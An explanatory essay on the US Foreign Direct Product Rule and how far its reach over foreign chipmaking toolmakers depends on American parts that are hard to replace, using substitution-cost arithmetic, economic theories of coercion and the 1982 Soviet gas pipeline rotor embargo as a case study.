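# How far the US Foreign Direct Product Rule depends on American parts that others cannot replace

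## What the rule covers and whom it binds

The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) applies US export controls to goods made outside the United States with American technology, software or equipment. It is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's rules on which goods, software and technology need a licence to be exported, or re-exported from one foreign country to another. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the EAR. Under the FDPR, a company in Asia or Europe may need a US licence to sell its own product to a customer in China, even if the product has never been in the United States.

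The US government adopted the rule in 1959. *Out of Control*, a 2026 comment by Teter in the Chicago Journal of International Law, describes sixty quiet years in which the rule covered military goods and satellites. Since 2020 BIS has applied it to China's chip industry, and in particular to foreign toolmakers, the companies that make the machines used in chip factories. Toolmakers may be able to replace their American parts and software, and Chinese chip factories, or fabs, may be able to replace the foreign machines with Chinese ones. How much control the United States keeps depends on how far either replacement can go.

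Chipmaking machines matter for artificial intelligence because developers need many advanced chips to train and run large AI models, and a country that cannot buy those chips has to make them. BIS has described its controls as a limit on China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. A shipment of chips adds a fixed amount of computing power, whereas a machine installed in a fab helps produce new chips for years. BIS is concerned about what this computing power makes possible, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses of models trained on it.

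### American content

BIS has jurisdiction only over goods that are "subject to the EAR". According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, these include everything physically in the United States and everything of American origin, wherever it is now. They also include foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled American content or fall under the FDPR. Whether the seller of such a good needs a licence depends on what the good is, where it is going, who will receive it and what for.

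The de minimis rule is based on the value of a product's controlled American content. The exporter adds up the value of the controlled American parts and any American software bundled with the product, then divides by the product's total value. A part is controlled, roughly, if it would itself need a licence for the product's destination. If the share is 25 percent or less, the product falls outside the EAR under this rule for most countries, including China. The limit is 10 percent for the most heavily embargoed countries, such as Iran and Cuba. The exporter must keep records showing whether the figures are market prices or estimates built up from costs.

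For some goods the limit is zero, so any controlled American content brings them under US export controls. BIS sets a zero limit for certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, when they will be used to make the most advanced chips. It does the same for listed types of chipmaking machine that contain an American chip and are bound for China or for particular Chinese fabs.

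### The FDPR's test

Whether the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) covers a good depends on how it was made, regardless of its value. The test has several steps, and the details differ between the rule's versions, all of which are in 15 CFR 734.9.

1. **Technology or software.** The exporter asks whether the good is the "direct product", meaning the immediate result, of American technology or software of a listed kind. Technology here means information, such as designs and process recipes. Each version has its own list of classification codes. The version for Huawei, for example, has codes from the electronics, computing and telecommunications categories.

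2. **Plant or major equipment.** If the answer is no, the exporter looks at the factory. The good is still covered if the plant, or a "major component" of it, is itself a direct product of listed American technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, and under the versions aimed at chips it makes no difference in which country someone built that equipment. One essential American-designed tester on a foreign production line can therefore be enough. BIS has declined to publish a list of essential equipment for assembly and testing, and leaves each company to judge its own line.

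3. **Type of good.** Most versions cover only goods in listed categories. The versions that BIS wrote for Huawei and for Chinese AI and supercomputing organisations have no such limit, and reach any item that passes the steps above.

4. **Destination or buyer.** Some versions apply by country. Others apply to buyers on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, which BIS often refuses. A footnote beside the buyer's name shows which version applies: footnote 1 for Huawei and its affiliates, footnote 4 for the AI and supercomputing group, footnote 5 for certain companies in chipmaking. The seller must have "knowledge" that a listed company is a party to the deal, or that the good will go into something the company makes or orders. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability.

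Critics focus on the third step. Teter argues that the Entity List versions don't limit the type of good, so they can cover a games console or a family car, neither of which threatens national security. That is a fair reading of footnotes 1 and 4, but it goes too far for footnote 5, which Teter groups with them, because the current text confines footnote 5 to listed chipmaking equipment.

### A machine with 3 percent American content

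Suppose a foreign toolmaker builds a wafer-processing machine of a type on the footnote 5 list and sells it for $10 million to a Chinese fab designated under that footnote. Goods shipped from the toolmaker's country are not exempt. The machine's only American parts are vacuum valves and seals worth $300,000, or 3 percent of the price, and none contains a chip. The de minimis test would not restrict the sale, since 3 percent is far below the 25 percent threshold.

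The machine's control board, however, holds a chip that a German company designed and a Taiwanese fab made. The fab uses American deposition tools, which lay down the thin films that form the chip. These tools are direct products of American technology and the fab cannot make the chip without them, so they are major components of the plant and the chip is a product of that plant. Since December 2024 the footnote 5 version of the rule has also covered a machine that merely contains such a chip. Because the buyer is on the list, the toolmaker needs an American licence, even though the chip may have cost only a few dollars.

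If the toolmaker buys its valves and seals from a Swiss supplier, the American content falls to zero but the rule still applies. To avoid the rule, the toolmaker would need chips from a fab with no essential American equipment, and would have to check its own factory and design process in the same way.

An American link can therefore take four forms. It can be a part, which the toolmaker can see on an invoice. It can be a chip inside a part, which came from a supplier's supplier and which the toolmaker may know little about. It can be software that engineers used to make the machine or that ships with it. Or it can be a production tool, in the toolmaker's own plant or in a fab several steps up the supply chain, that leaves no physical trace in the machine. Only the chipmaking-equipment versions of the rule include the link through a chip inside a part. Under the other versions, a covered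 part does not necessarily make the larger product covered, and the exporter has to test that product separately, as BIS explains in its answers on the Huawei version.

### The versions, 1959 to 2026

Until February 2022 the versions were split between a general prohibition and a footnote to the Entity List. BIS (2022) moved them into section 734.9 to make clear that they determine whether a good is subject to the EAR in the first place. *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, a guide by the training firm Learn Export Compliance, notes that BIS announced the Russian versions less than 24 hours after the invasion of Ukraine began, and that it reused the design of the Huawei version for the Chinese organisations under footnote 4. BIS later revised the Iranian version to carry out an Act of Congress that took effect in July 2024. It added the two equipment versions that December. Squire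 Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the December rules as aimed at delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.

| Date | What the version covers | Paragraph of 15 CFR 734.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Goods controlled for national security, to listed countries (the original rule in its present form) | (b) |
| Before 2020 | Satellite and military items | (c), (d) |
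| 2020 | Any item made with listed US technology, for Huawei and its affiliates (footnote 1) | (e)(1) |
| February 2022 | Goods for Russia and Belarus, and for their military buyers | (f), (g) |
| October 2022 | Any item for listed AI and supercomputing organisations (footnote 4); advanced computing chips; items for Chinese supercomputers | (e)(2), (h), (i) |
| 2023, revised 2024 | Goods for Iran | (j) |
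| December 2024 | Chipmaking machines for listed companies and advanced fabs (footnote 5); the most sensitive machines for China and other arms-embargoed countries | (e)(3), (k) |
| January 2025, removed November 2026 | AI model weights | (l) |

Paragraph (l), now repealed, extended the FDPR to model weights, the numbers set by training that determine how an AI model behaves. BIS did this by treating the computers in a data centre as the plant and the weights as its product. The paragraph was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that the Biden administration published in its last days. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the agency told its enforcement officials in 2025 not to apply the scheme. BIS formally repealed it in the rule on remote access to chips, effective 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's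 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this rule removes both paragraph (l) and the control on weights to which it referred. The versions of the FDPR now run from (b) to (k).

The number of buyers covered by the Entity List versions of the rule is less settled. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations. Teter puts the number of affected companies in the tens of thousands. The government suspended this change in November 2025, by Teter's account as part of a bargain with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Additions to the list have also slowed. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) counts 143 new entries in 2025 and none in the first half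 of 2026.

### Carve-outs

BIS exempts some goods because another government already controls them. For example, the zero limit for lithography machines does not apply when the country that first exports the machine has the same equipment on its own control list. Japan added such equipment in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024, so machines from either country are subject to the ordinary percentage limits. The December 2024 versions of the rule for equipment also exempt some countries.

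The exemptions reward governments for adopting similar controls and spare their companies a second licence application for the same sale. They also leave control of those sales to officials who can stop a shipment at their own border, so the US government depends on those officials to refuse the sales it would have refused.

### Why a foreign company obeys

BIS can declare a machine in a foreign warehouse subject to its rules, but it cannot seize the machine there. Its regulations provide for investigations abroad, checks before it grants a licence and visits after delivery. Its officers must act with due care and, as far as possible, within the host country's laws. The agency can also notify a company directly that particular goods are covered, and must confirm an oral notice in writing within two working days. Otherwise, it relies largely on sellers to examine their own supply chains.

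Fines are the most familiar sanction. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for each violation, and civil penalties of up to a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for shipping drives to Huawei without licences. Seagate makes its drives in Asia but is run from California, where American authorities can collect. A company with no assets, staff or sales in the United States has much less reason to fear a fine.

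A foreign company may still fear being cut off. If it breaks the rules, BIS can put it on the Entity List or temporarily bar it from American goods by order. Under the November 2026 rule, foreign companies that help others evade the new chip controls risk both. When BIS adds the FDPR to a listing, the company also loses access to many foreign goods. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities* quotes the agency's statement that this "will severely restrict their ability to obtain" American technology and foreign items made with it. A toolmaker could lose the American units inside its machines and the software its engineers use. American chipmakers, who are often among its largest customers, would also have reason to buy elsewhere.

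The same rule binds some companies tightly and others hardly at all. A European or Japanese toolmaker with American suppliers and customers will usually comply, because its sales to China are worth less than the rest of its business. A Chinese toolmaker that is already on the Entity List and sells only at home has little reason to comply, because it has already suffered most of the punishment.

Foreign companies could also challenge the rule in court. Teter thinks the Entity List versions probably violate international law or soon will, but rates the companies' chances as poor. Foreign governments have no effective forum, and American judges tend to defer when the executive invokes national security. Teter also expects the rule to make companies abroad more hesitant to rely on American products, which bears more directly on the rule's force. A toolmaker that changes suppliers has less to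 lose when BIS next threatens to cut it off.

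## What makes an American part hard to replace

A foreign toolmaker obeys the FDPR if losing its American suppliers and customers would cost it more than giving up sales in China. The cost of losing a supplier depends on what the toolmaker could buy instead. If no other company can match an American pressure gauge, Washington has leverage over the maker of every machine that needs it, but it has little if six companies in Germany and Japan sell equivalents.

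Most parts lie in between. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily buyers switch from one supplier's version of an input to another's. If the elasticity is 5 and one supplier's price rises by 1 percent relative to its rivals' prices, buyers cut their purchases from that supplier by about 5 percent relative to their purchases from the rivals. If the elasticity is 2, the cut is about 2 percent.

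### The cost of losing a supplier

The standard model in trade economics assumes that this elasticity stays the same whatever the prices. Suppose a toolmaker buys vacuum valves from several companies, and one of them receives a share w of its spending on valves. That company stops selling. The toolmaker spreads its orders among the others as cheaply as it can, and the cost of getting the same performance from its valves rises by a factor of

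(1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1))

where s is the elasticity of substitution and is greater than 1.

The formula follows from how the model adds up costs. The cost of the valves as a group, raised to the power 1 − s, is a sum with one term for each supplier, and each term's share of the sum equals that supplier's share of spending. Removing a supplier with share w leaves 1 − w of the sum, and raising 1 − w to the power 1/(1 − s) gives the factor above. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses the same expression for the damage a dominant country does when it withholds an input.

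Losing a supplier with 10 percent of the spending makes the valves about 3 percent more expensive if s is 5, which the toolmaker would hardly notice. The increase is 11 percent if s is 2. If s is 1.1, the remaining suppliers' valves are such poor replacements that the increase is 187 percent.

The share matters as much as the elasticity, and its effect is far from proportional:

| Share of supply lost | Cost factor at s = 5 | Cost factor at s = 2 | Cost factor at s = 1.5 |
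|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 10 | 100 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 20 | 400 |

At s = 2, the factor doubles from 10 to 20 when the share of supply lost rises from 90 to 95 percent, because the buyer has half as much left. The last outside supplier therefore matters most.

The same arithmetic shows what the United States gains by binding foreign toolmakers. Suppose, with invented shares, that American companies make 50 percent of one kind of machine that Chinese fabs buy, three foreign toolmakers make 15 percent each, and Chinese companies make the other 5 percent. With s = 2, an embargo by the American companies alone doubles the fabs' costs. If the FDPR also stops the three foreign toolmakers from selling, costs rise twentyfold. But if one of the three removes its American links and keeps selling, costs rise only fivefold.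 The embargo is also weaker if the fabs have already switched to more Chinese machines. With a Chinese share of 10 percent at the start, the full embargo would raise costs tenfold instead of twentyfold.

These figures assume that the remaining suppliers can meet any level of demand without raising their prices. Clayton and colleagues assume this for countries too small to move world prices, but it fits China's chip industry poorly. A Chinese toolmaker with 5 percent of the market can't supply the other 95 percent within a year at any price, so the early damage would be greater than the formula predicts.

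The elasticity is also hard to measure. Clayton and colleagues set s at 6 for goods in general and at about 1.8 for financial services. With these values, the formula implies that losing 90 percent of foreign supply makes goods 58 percent more expensive and financial services about nineteen times as expensive. Neither value is specific to chipmaking machines. A specialised subsystem, meaning a unit the toolmaker buys in, such as a power generator, could have a much lower elasticity than goods in general.

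### A cheap part can stop an expensive machine

The formula applies to parts that can replace one another, such as valves from two makers. A valve can't replace a power generator, however cheap it becomes. Different kinds of part are complements, meaning the machine needs all of them, so w has to be the American share of one kind of part. The American share of the whole machine's cost has very little bearing here.

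Suppose a machine costs $10 million to build and contains $300,000 worth of valves, of which American companies supply 95 percent by value. With s = 2, losing the American valves raises the cost of the valves twentyfold, to $6 million, and makes the machine 57 percent more expensive. Wrongly putting the American valves' share of the whole machine's cost, which is less than 3 percent, into the formula gives an increase of only about 3 percent.

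A shortage of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, could also cost a whole economy far more than their exporter earns from them. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, puts China's 2024 earnings from exporting rare earths and magnets at about $3.4 billion. He cites an estimate by researchers at the US Geological Survey that a 30 percent disruption to American supplies of just one of these metals, neodymium, would cut US output by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion.

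The problem also extends up the supply chain, because a valve maker needs special seals and the seal maker needs special polymers. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) models an economy in which each product requires several customised inputs, whose makers need customised inputs of their own. In the model, such a network can fail abruptly. Many companies protect themselves by buying key inputs from more than one supplier, and a toolmaker that already does so for its American parts would find them much easier to replace.

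### Fifty links

Besides managing cost, a toolmaker has to satisfy a legal test. Under the 25 percent de minimis limit, a toolmaker whose machine has 30 percent controlled American content only has to remove enough to reach 25 percent, so it can replace the easiest parts and keep the rest.

When a rule sets no minimum American share, a toolmaker that has replaced 49 of its 50 American links still needs the licence. Suppose each link can be replaced with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The chance of replacing all 50 is then 0.95^50, or 7.7 percent. If each probability is 0.99, the chance rises to 61 percent.

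The 7.7 percent figure assumes that the links are independent, but many share an obstacle. For example, dozens of chips on different circuit boards may all come from fabs that use American tools. A toolmaker that overcame this obstacle would remove all of those links at once, so its overall chance could be much better than 7.7 percent. But the chance of replacing every link can never exceed the chance of replacing the hardest one. If a single chip has only a 10 percent chance of a replacement, the overall chance is at most 10 percent, however easy the valves are to replace.

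The American government's control therefore depends on how much of the American content is hard to replace if the legal threshold is a percentage above zero, but on the single part that is hardest to replace if the threshold is zero. That part may be worth only a few dollars.

### Comply, redesign or defy

A toolmaker facing the FDPR can comply and give up the restricted sales, redesign its machines so that the rule no longer covers them, or sell the existing ones without a licence and hope that BIS doesn't act. The following numbers are invented to show how the choice works.

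The restricted sales earn the toolmaker a margin of €400 million a year. Redesigning the machine to remove every American link costs €600 million upfront and takes three years. The company looks ten years ahead and discounts future money at 5 percent a year. Sales would resume in year four, and the margins from years four to ten are worth about €2 billion today. If the redesigned machine were certain to stay legal, the company would spend €600 million to get €2 billion.

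It isn't certain. BIS can write a new version of the rule, or the toolmaker's own government can adopt a similar control. Redesign breaks even if the chance that the sales stay legal is 600 divided by 2,000, or 30 percent. The threshold is quite sensitive to delay and to Chinese competition:

| Assumption | Value today of recovered sales | Chance of staying legal at which redesign breaks even |
|---|---|---|
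| Redesign takes three years, sales last to year ten | €2.0 billion | 30% |
| Redesign takes five years, sales last to year ten | €1.36 billion | 44% |
| Redesign takes three years, Chinese machines take the market after year six | €0.94 billion | 64% |
| Redesign takes five years, Chinese machines take the market after year six | €0.3 billion | Never pays |

Chinese toolmakers reduce a foreign toolmaker's incentive to design out American parts, because the foreign company may have no customers left in China by the time it has an unrestricted machine to sell. A foreign company may therefore stay dependent on American parts because it expects to lose the Chinese market anyway.

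The calculation assumes that legality is decided once, by chance, at the start. If there is instead a constant yearly chance that some government closes the gap for good, redesign is profitable in the basic case as long as that chance is below about 17 percent. If the market disappears after year six, the chance must be below about 9 percent. BIS wrote new versions of the rule aimed at Chinese buyers in 2020, 2022 and 2024, but none closed every gap.

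Suppose the toolmaker earns another €1.5 billion a year from the rest of its business and couldn't run any of it without American suppliers and customers. It keeps that €1.5 billion if it complies. If it defies the rule, it earns €1.9 billion a year if BIS doesn't respond and, on the harshest assumption, nothing if BIS cuts it off. It can therefore expect to earn more by defying the rule only if the chance of being cut off is below 21 percent.

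Replacing some American parts can weaken the rule even when the machine remains subject to it. If the company had replaced enough American inputs to keep half of its other business after a cut-off, it would gain from defying the rule if the risk of punishment were no more than 35 percent. A Chinese toolmaker already on the Entity List would accept a risk close to 100 percent.

### Economic theories of coercion

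Clayton and colleagues build their theory on the same comparison. The dominant country, which they call a hegemon, has no legal authority over foreign companies, so it makes each one choose between meeting its demands and losing the inputs it controls. A company accepts as long as complying costs less than losing access. In the example above, with punishment certain, the toolmaker would accept demands costing up to €1.9 billion a year, everything it earns, and complying with the US demands costs only €400 million.

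In the model, economies of scale make such threats more powerful. A system that serves the whole world is cheaper and better than one that serves a single country, so the national alternative is a poor fallback. Foreign governments respond by subsidising the alternative or restricting the hegemon's product. Each ignores the harm to the others, and together they break up the world economy more than is good for any of them. In the simplest version, about payment systems, every country cuts itself off completely. That version is deliberately stark, so its result is best read as showing the direction of the pressure.

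This implies that a hegemon can preserve its power by committing itself to limited demands, because foreign companies then have less reason to leave. The FDPR's history since 2020 gives toolmakers little assurance of such limits, since BIS can widen the rule by regulation.

In a companion paper relevant to the carve-outs for Dutch and Japanese machines, Clayton and colleagues compare pressuring foreign companies with pressuring their governments. Companies are easy to coerce because each considers only its own losses from complying, which may be far smaller than the hegemon's gain. Governments are harder to coerce, but they can influence companies over which the hegemon has little direct power, such as a toolmaker that uses few American parts. The less the United States can use American parts as leverage, the more it needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to regulate such companies themselves.

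*International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) uses a related measure of a country's leverage. This is the share of the target's imports that the country supplies, averaged across sectors and weighted inversely by each sector's trade elasticity. In the simplest models, that elasticity is s − 1. The measure nearly matches the formula above when the share is small, but differs more at the high shares that matter for chipmaking. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) allows for substitution among the suppliers of each input, and finds that the trade balance between two countries explains almost none of the power between them. A country may therefore sell a partner far more than it buys from it and still depend on that partner for something it can't replace.

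None of this work measures American control over chipmaking machines. Clayton and colleagues estimate that American power over other countries comes largely from finance and Chinese power from manufacturing, but they group all goods and non-financial services together. They acknowledge that such broad categories can hide control over narrower inputs. Their estimates would not show, for example, control over a vacuum valve with no good substitute.

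Political scientists have put more weight on the structure of networks than on prices. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because large hubs are efficient and new members prefer to join where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or stop others from using it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state also needs agencies and laws capable of using that authority.

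Farrell and Newman's cases are bank messaging and the internet, where a hub becomes more useful as more people join. Valves do not become more useful this way, and the theory excludes ordinary commodities with many suppliers. The closest thing to a hub in chipmaking is the small group of fabs and toolmakers on which everyone else relies. The FDPR gives BIS legal authority over them, and BIS learns who buys what from licence applications. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and Farrell and Newman expect that governments will have to cooperate when hubs are spread over several countries.

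Whether irreplaceable parts give the United States strong control over China is disputed. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Texas National Security Review, 2025) questions whether export controls are as potent as their advocates claim. Fishman sets three conditions for a chokepoint: one country or a close alliance holds a near monopoly, the target can't find substitutes quickly, and the country using it suffers much less than the target. Retaliation affects the third condition. In *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Farrell and Newman themselves describe a United States that faces the same weapons from others. Even an irreplaceable American part may give limited leverage if China can withhold rare earths in reply.

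### Short-run and long-run substitution

Buyers can replace a supplier much more easily over ten years than over one. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) estimates how imports respond when countries change the standard tariffs they charge most trading partners. The estimated elasticity is 0.76 in the short run and rises to about 2 over seven to ten years.

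If those figures were the elasticities of substitution between suppliers, losing a supplier with 10 percent of spending would raise the cost by 11 percent at an elasticity of 2. The formula wouldn't apply at 0.76, because in the model production stops when any supplier leaves if the elasticity is below 1. The estimates are averages over many traded goods and concern price changes, so they can't be applied directly to an embargo on specialised parts. They do suggest that a control can do serious damage at first and much less a decade later. The estimates of Clayton and colleagues are for the medium run, and leave out the initial period when companies can't yet rearrange their purchases.

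For chipmaking parts, much of the delay comes from qualification, the testing that a substitute must pass before anyone relies on it. A new valve has to hold a vacuum, survive corrosive gases and shed almost no particles onto the wafers. The toolmaker tests it on a bench and then in a machine. A fab then has to run wafers through the altered machine and compare the results, and may not want to interrupt a profitable production line for this. *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (2026) makes the same point about arms production, where qualification determines whether a nominal substitute is usable in time. A valve that a rival already sells may therefore not be a good substitute for another three years.

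New suppliers also need time to learn, because engineers discover most of a new part's faults by using it. A supplier with few customers therefore improves slowly, which keeps other customers away. Farrell and Newman describe this advantage of established hubs as one source of lock-in. Scale has a similar effect, since a supplier that sells a hundred units spreads its development costs over only those units, while the American incumbent may spread them over ten thousand.

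An export control can break this circle. While buyers can get American parts, few have a reason to accept an inferior rival. Once they cannot, the rival gains orders, experience and a larger output, and its product becomes a better substitute than it would have been without the control. Government subsidies or instructions to buy domestic products speed this up by moving many buyers to the rival at once.

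How long replacement takes depends on the product. In January 2020, as Fishman recounts, the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, whose government then restricted exports. American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year of the outbreak. A typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to reach production. Replacing a chipmaking subsystem presumably takes closer to the time needed for a mine, because these subsystems have years of testing behind them, although the time differs greatly between a valve and a laser light source.

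Fishman concludes that governments should avoid tightening controls in small steps, since each step gives the target a warning and time to adapt. But gradual tightening also has an advantage, because a government that applies the strictest rule at once will harm its own suppliers and allies before it knows whether a milder one would have been enough.

### The foreign availability test

Part 768 of the EAR, BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, sets out how to decide whether a substitute has made an export control ineffective. "Foreign availability" exists when an item of comparable quality is available in fact to the country concerned, from a source outside the United States, in sufficient quantity.

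The definitions make this test fairly demanding. An item is available in fact if the country produces it or can get it from a third country. Comparable quality covers function, technical approach, performance, ease of maintenance and service life. For countries such as China, a sufficient quantity is enough to meet the country's military needs, not just a few working samples, so that American exports would no longer add significantly to its military potential.

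An exporter can ask for a foreign availability assessment at any time, or within 90 days after BIS refuses it a licence. If the Commerce Department finds foreign availability, it removes the national security control or grants the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse. The President can override the finding, but must then negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end the availability. Persuading the Netherlands and Japan to adopt controls serves the same purpose without a formal finding.

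The Part 768 procedure fits the FDPR awkwardly. It covers only national security controls on items, so it appears to offer little to a company whose problem is that its buyer is on the Entity List. It also concerns finished items, whereas a foreign machine may be available only because BIS has chosen not to restrict the American parts inside it. BIS partly allows for this by asking applicants to state how far the foreign item relies on American technology and the value of its controlled American parts. The test covers only what a country can obtain now, not what it will be able to make in five years. The text still lists Estonia and Latvia as controlled countries, which suggests that BIS has paid it little attention for a long time.

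BIS applied it to chipmaking machines once, in a case that began in July 2014. SEMI, the industry association for chip equipment makers, claimed that Chinese companies already made plasma etchers comparable to those under US export controls. These machines cut circuit patterns into a wafer with ionised gas. That September, BIS began assessing etchers for features of 65 nanometres or less. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2015), officials visited a Chinese manufacturer and a Chinese fab that was using a domestic etcher. In February 2015 the Commerce Department found that all four conditions held and that the control was ineffective.

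The United States then proposed removing the etchers from the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civil and military uses. BIS also eased its own rule in May 2015, when its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the machines eligible for a licence exception for civilian buyers. The finding compared Chinese etchers with the control's 65-nanometre threshold rather than with the best American machines. Matching those machines is a harder standard, and it is the one that matters to a fab trying to make the most advanced chips.

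## American turbine rotors in the Soviet gas pipeline, 1982

In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from selling turbines built around American rotors to the Soviet Union. This was the first large test of US control over foreign equipment containing American parts. The administration banned sales by American companies in December 1981, extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and licensees in June 1982, and lifted it that November.

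The Soviet Union was building a 4,650-kilometre pipeline from the Urengoy gas field in Siberia to its western border, to supply West Germany, France, Italy and other countries. Gas loses pressure as it travels, so the line needed a compressor station roughly every 120 kilometres. Gas turbines drive the compressors, burning some of the gas from the pipe. Most stations were to have three 25-megawatt turbines, two running and one in reserve. A turbine cannot run without its rotor, the bladed shaft that spins inside it.

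### Who had the rotors

The turbines were a General Electric (GE) design, the Frame V. Three European companies built them under licence but bought the rotors from GE. A fourth, Alsthom-Atlantique of France, had a licence to make the rotors itself. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982), a secret assessment that the agency later released, lists the orders and what was at stake for each company:

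| Company | Order | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Nuovo Pignone (Italy) | 57 turbines | Up to one and a half years' sales |
| AEG-Kanis (West Germany) | 42 turbines | $250 million, with its parent company virtually bankrupt |
| John Brown (Britain) | 21 turbines | A loss of about $250 million, enough to bankrupt the turbine subsidiary |
| Alsthom-Atlantique (France) | 40 rotor sets | $60 million, less than 3 percent of its 1981 sales |

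GE's contract for rotors and other parts was worth $175 million, according to *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a brief for the US Congress (Hardt and Gold, 1982). That was about 12 percent of the $1.5 billion in contracts for the compressor stations. About 20 of the 120 rotor sets had reached Europe before the ban stopped the rest. John Brown had six, so the German and Italian companies had about 14.

Alsthom was the only other licensed source in Western Europe. It had bought the technology in 1980, with all the engineering drawings and specifications, and could make rotors without GE's help. The Soviet Union had ordered 40 sets from Alsthom in November 1981, a month before the ban. Together with the 20 already in Europe, they would have equipped half of the 120 turbines. Making rotors faster would have required a fairly costly expansion of Alsthom's plant.

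Half the turbines could have moved much more than half the gas. Of the 120 turbines, 40 were reserves, so 60 would have been three-quarters of the 80 meant to run at once. Gas flow also falls more slowly than compressor power. The CIA estimated that the line could carry about 25 billion cubic metres a year, or 85 percent of its designed capacity, without its full set of equipment. This was more than West European customers had contracted for or were likely to buy in the late 1980s.

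### From American companies to foreign licensees

President Reagan imposed the December ban in response to martial law in Poland, which he blamed on the Soviet Union. His administration also opposed the pipeline because it would earn the Soviet Union foreign currency and make Western Europe depend on Soviet gas.

The first version of the ban covered only exports from the United States, and some buyers could easily get around it. Caterpillar lost an order for 200 pipelaying machines, while its Japanese rival Komatsu signed contracts for 900. "If you can't buy from Caterpillar, you simply buy from Komatsu," a spokesperson told the Multinational Monitor (1982). Rotors were much harder to replace, and Alsthom was the obvious alternative supplier.

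The State Department opposed extending the ban to subsidiaries and licensees. According to the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982), an options paper from February, one reason was that the United States was still trying to persuade its allies to adopt similar measures. Officials at the Pentagon and the White House who wanted more economic pressure on the Soviet Union won the argument, and Reagan extended the ban on 18 June. According to Hardt and Gold, the extension was meant to stop Alsthom from replacing the missing GE parts.

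The Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982) traces the order's legal basis to a clause that American rules had required in technology contracts since the early 1950s. Under the clause, the foreign buyer agreed to follow US regulations when selling the technology, or products made with it, to other countries. The order therefore covered goods made abroad with American technology, as the FDPR does now. Alsthom's managers argued that their licence restricted sales of the technology but not of products made with it, and that the United States could not apply a ban retroactively. Some of the administration's legal experts expected a quagmire and warned that foreign governments could block the order within their jurisdictions.

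### How long a substitute would take

When Reagan extended the ban, officials told reporters that it would delay the pipeline by one to three years. By late July, their estimate was up to two years. Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told a Senate subcommittee that the embargo was unlikely to cause significant delay by itself.

The CIA's estimates depended on whether foreign companies would obey. In its undated *Comments on Scope of Sanctions Involving Oil and Gas Equipment Exports*, written before the June extension, the CIA expected the original ban to delay the compressors by one to two years. It thought this would matter little, because harsh conditions in Siberia would probably delay construction by as long. But if the United States could effectively bind subsidiaries and licensees, the CIA expected the project to stop in its planned form. The only workable alternative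 would be to redesign it around British Rolls-Royce turbines, which could still allow completion by 1987 or 1988.

Maurice Ernst, the National Intelligence Council's officer for economics, doubted that any single figure for the delay was useful. His February memo, *Some Perspectives on the Pipeline* (Ernst, 1982), argued that the Soviet Union would combine several sources of equipment, so the delay would be shorter than the estimate for any one source. The Soviet Union was already building more long-distance gas pipelines than the rest of the world combined, most of them with its own 10-megawatt compressors. Ernst noted that others called the GE machines "1950's technology". Soviet engineers valued them for their record of reliability, but a cruder machine could do the job with more fuel and maintenance.

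By August the CIA expected the ban to fail. It judged that Soviet deliveries could begin on time in late 1984, using spare capacity in existing pipelines. The new line could open in late 1985 and reach nearly full volume in 1987, about a year later than without the sanctions. The agency thought the Soviet Union would most likely use Alsthom's rotors. The next most likely option was Western help in making rotors for a Soviet 25-megawatt turbine, followed by a redesign with smaller turbines.

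Only the last of these would cause much difficulty. If the Soviet Union had to equip the line alone, it would have to take turbines from domestic pipelines, and could lose up to 30 billion cubic metres of gas a year at home, roughly the new line's annual volume, for a year or two. In a September memo about a leaked CIA paper, the CIA's *SNIE on Pipeline Issues*, an official noted that many policymakers were unhappy with the agency's conclusions and that its director wanted a new estimate covering the whole subject.

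### Four governments respond

France acted first, ordering its companies on 22 July to honour their contracts and make the 1982 deliveries on schedule. Dresser France, which had an order for 21 compressors, was in a harder position because its parent company in Dallas had told it to stop work. In August the government used a 1959 law to requisition the company's services and ordered it to finish the job.

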